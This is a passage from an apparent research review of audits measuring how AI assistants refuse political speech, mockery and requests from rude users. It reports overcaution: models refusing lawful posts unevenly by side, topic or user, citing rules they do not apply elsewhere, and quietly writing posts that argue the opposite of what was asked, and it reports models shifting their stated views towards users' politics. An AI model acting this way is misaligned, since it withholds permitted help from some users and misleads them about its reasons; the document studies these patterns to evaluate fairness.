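In April 2025, models complied with 61 percent of the requests to argue for traditional gender roles and 92.6 percent of the same requests with the genders reversed. Reversing the genders changes the view but not the tone, so models seem to have treated the two views differently. But governments have enforced traditional gender roles by law, and hardly anyone campaigns for the reverse, so a model may treat the reversed version as a harmless thought experiment. The gap doesn't show how models would handle requests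 about rent control, where both sides have supporters.

SpeechMap also gives each laboratory an index, a six-month moving average weighted toward its newest models. When the index began, xAI ranked first, the French company Mistral AI second and Google seventh, while OpenAI was 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19. In the later update, Mistral had overtaken xAI, Google DeepMind was third, and Anthropic was 20th with an index of 39.3. xAI lost first place because of one model, Grok 4.20, which completed 98.2 percent of requests when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6 percent when it didn't.

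A laboratory's models may score low on the index while refusing both sides equally, so a low score doesn't prove bias. A high score, however, limits how biased a model can be. If requests were split evenly between two sides and a model completed 98 percent of them, it would complete 96 percent of the less favoured side's requests even if it refused only that side.

The scores also depend on the grader. To save money, SpeechMap replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and regraded its whole collection. The overall share of complete answers barely changed, but about 5 percent of individual grades changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive". Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 34.9 to 29.0 percent, and Anthropic's index fell by 3.6 points, more than any other laboratory's. Because xAI competes on the leaderboard, a grader from a company with no models on it would be more reassuring.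 But hedged answers are hard to classify, and stricter grading of them could explain the drop without any favouritism.

### Arguments and Facebook posts

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent 64 requests to each of eight models in *That Violates My Policies*, a study for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The topics included transgender athletes in women's sport, reparations for racism in the United States, and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. Twenty-four requests asked what arguments people make for a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

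The table shows the share of requests each model accepted in August and September 2025 and its score in the think tank's wider ranking of "free-speech culture".

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Free-speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58% |
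| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 22% |

Six of the eight models were more willing to explain a position than to write a post promoting it. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied arguments for contentious views every time but wrote only 58 percent of the posts. The two sets of requests weren't the same size, so some of the difference may come from their topics. Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and all those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

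Only 16 of the 66 possible points in the wider ranking depend on the test requests. The rest are for things such as clear usage policies, transparency about training and explicit commitments to free expression. Mistral's model accepted almost every request but ranked sixth because the company did badly on those other measures. The acceptance rates are more relevant to someone who only wants help with a post.

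The think tank had tested three of the companies in February 2024. By its 2025 report, acceptance rates had risen from 36 to 73 percent for Anthropic, from 46 to 91 percent for Google, and from 71 to 80 percent for OpenAI. The 2024 report, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, said that chatbots were generally willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other, though it called the evidence for this anecdotal. The 2025 report gives results by task but not by political side, so it can't show whether that imbalance has shrunk. The researchers also sent each request only once, so one different answer to a request for a post would change a model's rate by 2.5 percentage points.

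### Posts that argue the opposite

In a companion chapter to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University used models to turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 questions, such as whether public broadcasting should keep its funding. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each answer.

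None of the models openly refused anything, but some wrote posts that argued the opposite of what was requested. When Greene and Shapiro requested a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22 percent of the time. Grok did so 6 percent of the time and Gemini 3 percent. When they requested "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11 percent of the time and DeepSeek 13 percent. For example, when asked for a post accusing China of destabilising the Middle East, DeepSeek wrote that China respects international law.

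GPT-4o also identified which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Random grading errors can't easily explain the results, because the same grader found far fewer reversals by Gemini. Still, "yes" and "no" don't correspond to left and right. The questions assumed that the headline was true, so "no" could mean arguing that event organisers needn't prioritise safety. GPT-4o reversed sides most often on free speech, writing in favour of it in four of the five cases where it should have argued against it.

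An automated audit that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would give all four models a perfect score, even though someone who gets the wrong post will probably notice.

### Refusals that follow the topic

Many refusals depend more on the subject than on the side taken. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* describes a test in which members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten widely used models to criticise governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, as permissive ones, such as Japan's.

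AI Watchman, the project behind the Wikipedia repetition test, was built to detect such patterns over time. Dai and colleagues ran the test about every two weeks on 3,121 pages covering 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused most often on pages about American political figures, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. That order doesn't fit a simple preference for one party.

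Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not increase. In the following week, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent as it began to refuse "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion pages then reached 30 percent. OpenAI had not announced any change of policy on abortion.

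Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication in the same week, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection. Chance may also explain part of the apparent change, because each round tested each page only once. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page on anti-abortion movements before the researchers requested it 100 more times, and it then refused most of those requests. An earlier success therefore doesn't prove that the model used to accept a page reliably. The evidence is stronger for "History of abortion", which GPT-4.1 refused all 100 times, while it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

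Neither change clearly favoured a side. GPT-4.1 refused general pages about abortion as well as the page on anti-abortion movements, which could frustrate both supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

### An experiment on the person asking

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six assistants treat users differently because of their politics. The study's plan was preregistered, meaning the main choices were public before data collection began. It followed the logic of the CV experiment in Boston and Chicago, using scripted users who differed only in their political views.

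Each simulated user began with small talk, explained their views on a topic over several messages, and thanked the assistant. They then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice more for an answer. On political topics, they finally asked the assistant to guess their politics on a scale from 0 to 10. The guesses followed the assigned views closely, so the assistants had inferred the users' politics.

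There were five topics:

| Topic | Why the study included it | Versions of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Contested | Five, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal |
| Catalan independence | Contested | Five, from strongly unionist to strongly pro-independence |
| Climate change | Scientific consensus | Five, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting |
| Nazism | Moral consensus | Two, sympathetic and neutral |
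| Pineapple on pizza | Nothing at stake | Three, against, indifferent and in favour |

Each topic also had a version in which the user revealed nothing, making 25 combinations of topic and user. Running 50 conversations for each combination on each of six systems gave 7,500 in total.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers and agreed on 93.9 percent of them. Both models were also being tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either grader alone. The graders first classified whether the assistant had taken a position and, if so, rated it from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

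### Who got an answer about abortion

The systems differed most on abortion:

| System | Declined to take a position | Declined more often for | Average position, lowest to highest group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Conservatives | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Conservatives | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Conservatives | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Neither side | 0.1 to 4.1 |
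| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Everyone except strong conservatives | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | Everyone | None |

Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else, including strong liberals. Some of the positions supported legal abortion and others opposed it, so the difference doesn't show that Claude agreed with conservatives.

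Three other systems showed the opposite pattern. The study's regression estimates imply that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek refused strongly conservative users about 12 percentage points more often than strongly liberal ones, and that Mistral's model refused them about 24 points more often. GPT-5.5 still answered most users on both sides.

Timoneda classifies systems by whom they answer and whether their position changes with the user. GPT-5.5 is an "engager" because it answers most people and shifts towards their views. Gemma is an "abstainer", and Claude is a "selective abstainer" because it answers some users and not others. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are "conditional engagers", which seldom answer but move towards the user's views when they do. A system that gives nearly everyone the same answer has a "fixed position". An average score can hide these differences, because a system that gave liberals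 a 10 and conservatives a 0 would average 5, the same as one that gave everyone a 5.

DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its earlier replies had already moved towards the user's opinion. In its last reply before the question, its average position was 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. Claude stayed neutral for three replies and then leaned towards strong conservatives' views in the fourth, although it always argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. That shift may have made it harder for Claude to return to neutrality when these users asked for its view, but the experiment didn't test this.

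A weakness of the design is that all 50 conversations for a given kind of user repeated the same scripted messages, so an unusual phrase in the strongly conservative script could have affected all 50. Testing several scripts for each view would show whether Claude was responding to the user's politics or to the wording of one script.

### When a balanced answer counts as a refusal

Much of the difference between this study and other audits comes from how it defines a refusal. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the assistant gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as taking a position, because holding a moderate opinion isn't the same as declining to judge.

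By this standard, an assistant can refuse almost everyone and still be informative. Many of the GPT-4o answers that gave Fisher and colleagues several views would probably count as refusals here. The definition suits the experiment because the user asked what the assistant thought, but it doesn't measure whether the assistant would help a user express an opinion. For example, a conservative who can't get Gemma's view on abortion might still get a good draft of a letter opposing abortion.

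Four audits of Claude show that results depend heavily on the task and the definition used. The audits also tested different versions of Claude, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task or the definition.

| Audit | Claude model | Request | What counts as a refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 | Essays, stories and other tasks for opposing sides | Not doing the task | 3% |
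| Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues | Sonnet 4 | Arguments and Facebook posts | Declining or contradicting the request | 27% |
| SpeechMap | Sonnet 4.6 | Contentious speech | Anything less than a complete answer | 71% |
| Timoneda | Opus 4.8 | The assistant's own view on abortion | Not stating a view | 92% |

Companies also rank differently when their models are asked to write a post for a user than when they are asked for their own opinion. Grok 4 accepted every request in the Future of Free Speech audit, but Grok 4.3 declined to give its own view on abortion in 85 percent of answers. OpenAI was near the bottom of SpeechMap's first index, but its GPT-5.5 was by far the most willing to state an opinion.

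### Topics with less disagreement

How a system treated users in Timoneda's experiment depended on the topic. Claude declined to take a position on Catalan independence in 96 percent of answers, but no longer favoured any group of users. DeepSeek, which had mostly declined on abortion, answered most questions about Catalonia and adapted its answers to the user.

On climate change, four of the six systems gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer. Gemma took a position in only 52 to 58 percent of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96 percent for everyone else. When it did take a position, it stayed close to the scientific consensus, so the difference was mainly in whether it took one. Grok 4.3 answered sceptics but played down the problem. Its average position was 6.8 for strong sceptics, compared with 9.6 when it had no information about the user. All six systems condemned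 Nazism, even when the user was sympathetic to it.

Every system moved towards the user's taste in pizza. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a choice, since the systems can agree with users when nothing is at stake. That inference is weaker for Mistral's model, which still declined to take a side on pizza in 58 percent of its answers to the main question and may avoid opinions more generally.

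The conversations about abortion ended with a question about gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's position on abortion. The other systems had inferred the user's general politics, but that didn't affect their answers.

### Personas and biographies

A quicker way to test for bias is to tell the model who the user is. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues wrote 2,700 short biographies that varied a user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. They put a biography before each survey question and asked the models to answer on a five-point scale. Their ten models included two recent ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

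Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59 percent of these prompts, even after retries, and it failed more often when the biography was conservative. Some of those failures may have been answers in the wrong format rather than refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model from Meta, refused conservative-coded personas 1.6 times as often as liberal-coded ones. That ratio doesn't show how often either group was refused, since it could mean 1.6 percent versus 1 percent or 48 percent versus 30 percent.

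Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the biography prompts on the first attempt. When it answered, its position differed by 0.61 points between liberal and conservative users. The gap was 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open models tested. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

The wording of a question could have a similar effect even without a biography. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the words reversed which side GPT-6 Luna supported in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, and which side Claude Haiku 5.5 supported in at most 0.9 percent. An auditor who wants to change the tone but not the view therefore has to avoid words that signal a political camp.

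In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 small and medium-sized open models questions such as whether a Black person would label a text as offensive. The persona was someone whose judgement the model had to predict, not the user. The 15 personas varied by gender, race, religion and disability, and none was political.

On average, the models refused about 15 percent of requests involving a Black person and about 4 percent of those involving an able-bodied person. The difference could reflect bias, but it could also come from models avoiding generalisations about what a racial group thinks. The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task and then the persona. When the task was to rate offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of requests and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent. Newer models generally refused less, although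 Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than the first-generation Gemma models.

### Where the results agree

Few of these studies support the idea that assistants in general refuse conservatives. Several results point that way, including SpeechMap's gender-role requests, the abortion answers from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the persona results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite, and Grok 4.3 declined both sides about equally often. No comparable result shows a system clearly refusing to write for liberals, but neither Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues nor SpeechMap's index reported results by side.

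The evidence that refusals depend on topic is more consistent. In two separate audits, Chinese models refused requests about subjects sensitive in China, and Claude was more likely to answer conservatives on abortion but not on Catalonia. None of the studies crossed tone with view or user, so they can't show whether an insulting request would have widened the gaps between views or users.

Results also change between versions of the same product. SpeechMap's score for the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent after xAI rewrote its system prompt, without training a new model. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. After users pressed a second time for an answer, Grok 3 took a position with 56 percent of strong liberals and 68 percent of moderate ones, and it adapted its position to users on both sides.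 At the same point, Grok 4.3 answered 62 percent of moderate conservatives, and it no longer adapted its position to liberals.

That change would have been easy to miss because, if refusals count as 5, the middle of the scale, the average position moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. Timoneda could detect the difference because the earlier conversations had been saved, but couldn't test Grok 3 further, since it was no longer available.

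## Are limits on insult, mockery and incitement applied evenly?

An assistant could write civil posts for both sides of a debate and still apply its limits on hostile requests unevenly. To detect this, an auditor has to vary both the hostility of a request and its viewpoint or target. Few audits vary both, but several from 2025 and 2026 come close.

### Flyers, limericks and violence

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models are more reluctant to criticise repressive governments than other governments. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models seven kinds of request about the authorities in ten places. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which the Board called permissive, rarely or never punish people for criticising the authorities. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against such criticism.

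Two of the requests were for criticism in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two were for a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified and a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing" such violence. Each request had four versions, aimed at a high office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole. The Board repeated everything five times and received 13,524 responses, slightly fewer than the planned 14,000 because of technical failures.

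The Board counted a limerick that flattered its target as a refusal. Automated classifiers labelled the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

| Request | Refused, permissive states | Refused, restrictive states |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Argument for violence or violent limerick | 94% | 92% |

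Mockery doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Most models refused the flyer more often than the limerick, even though a limerick ridicules its target and a flyer can be sober. When Claude Opus 4.1 declined to write a flyer about the Chinese government, it said such material could "escalate tension" and put people at risk.

Some of the gap between states may reflect concern for the user's safety. The flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, and protesting is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. But the request didn't include the user's location, and the Board sent its requests from Australia. Someone planning a demonstration in Brisbane against the Saudi government would need the same flyer and face much less danger.

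The study varied the target of criticism, but every flyer and limerick was hostile to the authorities, so it didn't test whether a model that refused to attack China's president, Xi Jinping, would have agreed to praise him.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, and 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning. DeepSeek's two models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

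### Different rules for different leaders

The averages hide large differences between models. This table covers only the flyers and limericks:

| Model | Refused, permissive states | Refused, restrictive states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
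| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious about everyone, and Claude Opus 4.1 was stricter still, refusing about 55 percent of requests even for permissive states. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote everything they were asked to write.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 and 7.5 percent, respectively. Local laws against criticism can't explain this. The models may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive topic because of its dispute with China, but the Oversight Board didn't test that.

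Some models justified a refusal with a general rule that they didn't follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdogan of Turkey. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't target world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi, writing in one case that it didn't produce content attacking world leaders, but it wrote every flyer about Trump, Charles and Erdogan.

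A user who saw only the refusal about Erdogan would probably have believed the rule was neutral. The Board warns that models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable, so the stated rule may never have existed. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, that several AI companies had not immediately replied to questions about the study.

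### What the violence figures can show

The refusal rates for violence are nearly equal, which is evidence against a large double standard where models readily justify violence against one kind of government but not the other. It is weaker evidence that models apply the limit evenly, because both rates are close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for a difference.

Six of the ten models refused more than 97 percent of these requests. If a model refuses 97 percent overall and receives equal numbers of requests about each kind of state, its refusal rates for the two kinds can't differ by more than six percentage points. Any bias might appear only in milder requests, such as a limerick about a protester throwing an egg at the president.

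Only two models had refusal rates that left much room for a difference between states. Gemini 3 Flash refused 72 percent of the requests involving violence, with no meaningful gap between states. Grok 4 Fast refused 61 percent of them for permissive states and 89 percent for restrictive ones. Grok wrote every flyer and non-violent limerick, so an audit limited to those would have found no bias. The 28-point gap appeared only when the request involved violence, an interaction that a crossed design can detect.

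The Board's text may have the two averages, 94 and 92 percent, the wrong way round. It gives restrictive states the lower refusal rate, but Grok's gap alone would raise their ten-model average by almost three points, and the statistical appendix also points towards more refusals for those states. Whichever order is right, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The appendix compares odds, which show differences near 100 percent more clearly than percentages do. A rise in refusals from 97 to 99 percent, for example, roughly triples the odds. The odds of refusal for violent material were 1.25 times as high for restrictive states (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.64), while for flyers and limericks they were 8.6 times as high. Models therefore seem to have applied the limit on violence more evenly than they treated ordinary criticism, though most of the information about violence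 comes from the few models that sometimes complied.

Neither violent request was incitement in the American legal sense, because neither urged anyone to act immediately. An argument that violence against a government is justified can be a serious political position. Gemini 3 Flash made such an argument 46 percent of the time, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution and just war theory. A model that refuses to argue for violence against any government treats governments equally but still refuses a viewpoint.

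### Calls to organise

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated a request's purpose from its viewpoint more cleanly. They compared requests to express an opinion, such as help writing a statement about a policy, with requests to organise other people, such as help running a petition campaign about it. The requests supported or opposed the government, and concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Combining these factors across 18 topics gave 216 political requests, all lawful and nonviolent. Only the city names and the word for the government changed from one place to another.

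The four main Chinese models in the study, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about somewhere else. Refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government. The models also resisted peaceful campaigns in the government's favour, which a simple ban on anti-government views wouldn't explain.

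The models sometimes refused criticism that involved no organising, so the limit wasn't confined to collective action. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected more often instead of openly refusing.

This experiment is close to a crossed design because it varies purpose and viewpoint independently. But organising a petition is neither insult nor incitement, so the results don't show how the models would apply a rule about either.

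### Emotionally charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines whether a user's heated language affects the answer. The company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, charged liberal and charged conservative. The charged prompts used polarised language and provocative framing. One described immigration across the southern border as an invasion.

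GPT-5 Thinking graded answers from GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5. It gave each a bias score from 0 to 1, based on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hadn't requested that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they usually gave personal opinions, covered only one side or amplified emotion, and they rarely refused without justification. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, which had scored at most 0.138.

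OpenAI's results show that refusals were uncommon. But the company didn't publish refusal rates for each kind of prompt, so it's unclear whether furious conservatives were refused more often than furious liberals. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, but the figure is low partly because few users send politically slanted prompts.

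Four of the five versions form the grid that a crossed design needs, with two slants at two levels of charge. From their average bias scores, an auditor could calculate

interaction = (charged liberal − mild liberal) − (charged conservative − mild conservative).

OpenAI's finding about charged liberal prompts suggests that this would be above zero. The wording is a weakness, because the charged and mild prompts often contain different questions. On immigration, the mild conservative prompt is about the costs of an open border, while the charged one is about why the country doesn't use its military there. A difference in the answers could come from the emotion or from the change of question. To isolate the effect of emotion, OpenAI would have to keep the question about costs and add only the angry language.

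The prompts were also questions rather than requests for hostile writing, so they test whether an assistant stays fair when a user is angry, but not whether it will mock landlords as readily as tenants.

Independent evidence also suggests that charged prompts are harder to answer well. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) took prompts from Reddit posts that ranged from strongly for to strongly against a policy. They had 7,434 Americans rate the answers of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants approved less of answers to charged prompts than of answers to neutral ones, though the study didn't measure refusals.

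### Jokes between groups

The clearest evidence of uneven limits on mockery concerns social groups. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), Kim, Son and colleagues asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. They used 33 identities and 80 templates. Half the templates were openly malicious, such as a request for a joke attacking someone as lazy, and half asked for something lighthearted.

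The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the direction listed than its reverse. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical difference.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
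| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| American about Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

The models consistently allowed more jokes aimed at the more privileged group. Grok 4 treated the two groups in most pairs almost alike, but it still had a 25-point gap on race.

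GPT-4o also refused differently depending on who was joking about whom. When it refused a white speaker's joke about Black people, it declined outright 62.7 percent of the time. When it refused a Black speaker's joke about white people, it declined outright 25 percent of the time and offered a substitute joke 47.5 percent of the time.

A rule that allowed more mockery of the powerful than of the weak wouldn't be neutral about tone, because the same insult could be acceptable or not depending on its target. Many people think mocking the powerful is more acceptable, though, and a company could defend such a rule. Kim and colleagues think models should refuse malicious jokes whichever group they target, and stop blocking harmless ones just because they mention a group. The gaps in the table combine malicious and lighthearted requests, so they don't show which kind contributed more.

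These results concern group identity, so they don't show that models penalise political opinions. Being poor isn't a position on rent control, and a wealthy person may support it. The results do give an auditor a reason to check whether a model protects tenants from ridicule more than landlords, since many users would associate tenants with poverty and landlords with wealth. The five models are also old by late 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

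### When the user is rude

A user can also be rude to the assistant while asking for something harmless. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in July in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. Their simulated users wanted help with coding, facts, planning or writing, in English or Chinese. Over five messages, they went from a neutral request to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse.

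No model permanently ended a conversation in the first three turns, so a single insult was not enough. By the fifth turn, the models differed sharply. The table gives the share of 48 conversations with each model in which its fifth reply did each of these things:

| Model | Ended the conversation for good | Offered further help | Did some work on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 31% | 13% |
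| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 50% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The last column matters most to a user who needs the work done. The two Claude models always offered to continue but rarely did any of the task in that reply, so counting only permanent endings would make them look far more helpful than they were. But the graders saw only the final message and reply, so they may have misjudged some answers that depended on earlier messages.

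Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with users who stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. On the tasks both sets shared, models permanently ended 1 of 64 conversations with these users, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations. This suggests the insults made models more likely to end a conversation, but the messages differed in other ways too. The experiment also didn't vary the user's politics, so it can't show whether models tolerate more abuse from one side than the other.

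Emotion without rudeness can also increase refusals. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a statement of distress to otherwise unchanged requests. The share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer rose from 18.2 to 21.4 percent, and Qwen3 8B's share rose from 5.7 to 22.9 percent. Sometimes a model offered only reassurance and ignored the question. Both models are small, and users can be distressed without being hostile.

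*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that small open models sometimes refuse a harmless request because of one word, and that slurs and sexual terms are among the most likely triggers. A user who swears at an assistant might therefore be refused because of a particular word, even if the model would have tolerated the same hostility in milder language.

Other experiments on rude prompts measured accuracy instead of refusals. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that rude wording usually made answers slightly less accurate, while *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found small effects in both directions. A model that answers a rude exam question correctly might still refuse a rude request for a political post. To test that, an auditor could request posts for and against rent control, with and without the same opening insult, and compare the answers.

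## Why can a rule about tone end up penalising a view?

An assistant told to refuse only insults can still refuse one side of a debate more often than the other. It learns what counts as an insult largely from examples labelled by people or other models. Those labels may mix tone with content, lead the model to learn the wrong cue, or reflect the standards of whoever supplied them. The values a company trains for may also favour one side.

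### One label for two faults

Researchers at Facebook built Hateful Memes, a collection of about 10,000 memes, to test automated moderation. They labelled each meme either hateful or not, and decided against a separate category for offensive memes because they found the distinction "murky". A model trained on such labels gets no information about whether people objected to a meme's rudeness or its message.

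Herrmann and colleagues compared the label with their own separate labels for incivility and intolerance to see what it had captured. More than four-fifths of the intolerant memes in their sample were also uncivil, so a model could easily confuse the two.

The old label mostly followed intolerance. It agreed with the new intolerance label on 89 percent of memes and with the incivility label on 80 percent. But it missed most political intolerance:

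| What the meme contained | Number of memes | Share with the "hateful" label |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 208 | 92% |
| Gender intolerance | 153 | 92% |
| Religious intolerance | 186 | 91% |
| Political intolerance | 63 | 35% |
| Vulgar language | 537 | 60% |
| No incivility | 1,140 | 10% |

Political intolerance here means denying that opposing views are legitimate or calling for the elimination of political actors. About 35 percent of all the memes in the sample were labelled "hateful", so the label was no more common on politically intolerant memes than on memes in general. This is because Facebook's definition covers attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and disability, but not political allegiance.

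A company that used this label to enforce a rule about tone would in practice be enforcing a rule against certain kinds of content. Its filter might remove a meme that demeans a religion but keep one that says a party's supporters should lose the vote. If one side mostly attacked religious groups and the other mostly attacked its political opponents, the filter would remove a larger share of the first side's memes. Herrmann and colleagues didn't record the politics of the memes, so their data can't show whether this happens. They think a platform could reasonably give priority to attacks on identity, but should decide this openly instead of inheriting the choice from a dataset.

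Separate labels also changed the mistakes models made. The researchers trained two open models on the "hateful" label, then trained them on the new labels and tested how well they detected intolerance.

| Model | Trained to detect | Acceptable memes flagged | Objectionable memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hatefulness | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerance | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hatefulness | 4% | 58% |
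| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerance | 9% | 36% |

The models missed much less but raised more false alarms. The before and after results aren't directly comparable, because "objectionable" means hateful in one test and intolerant in the other.

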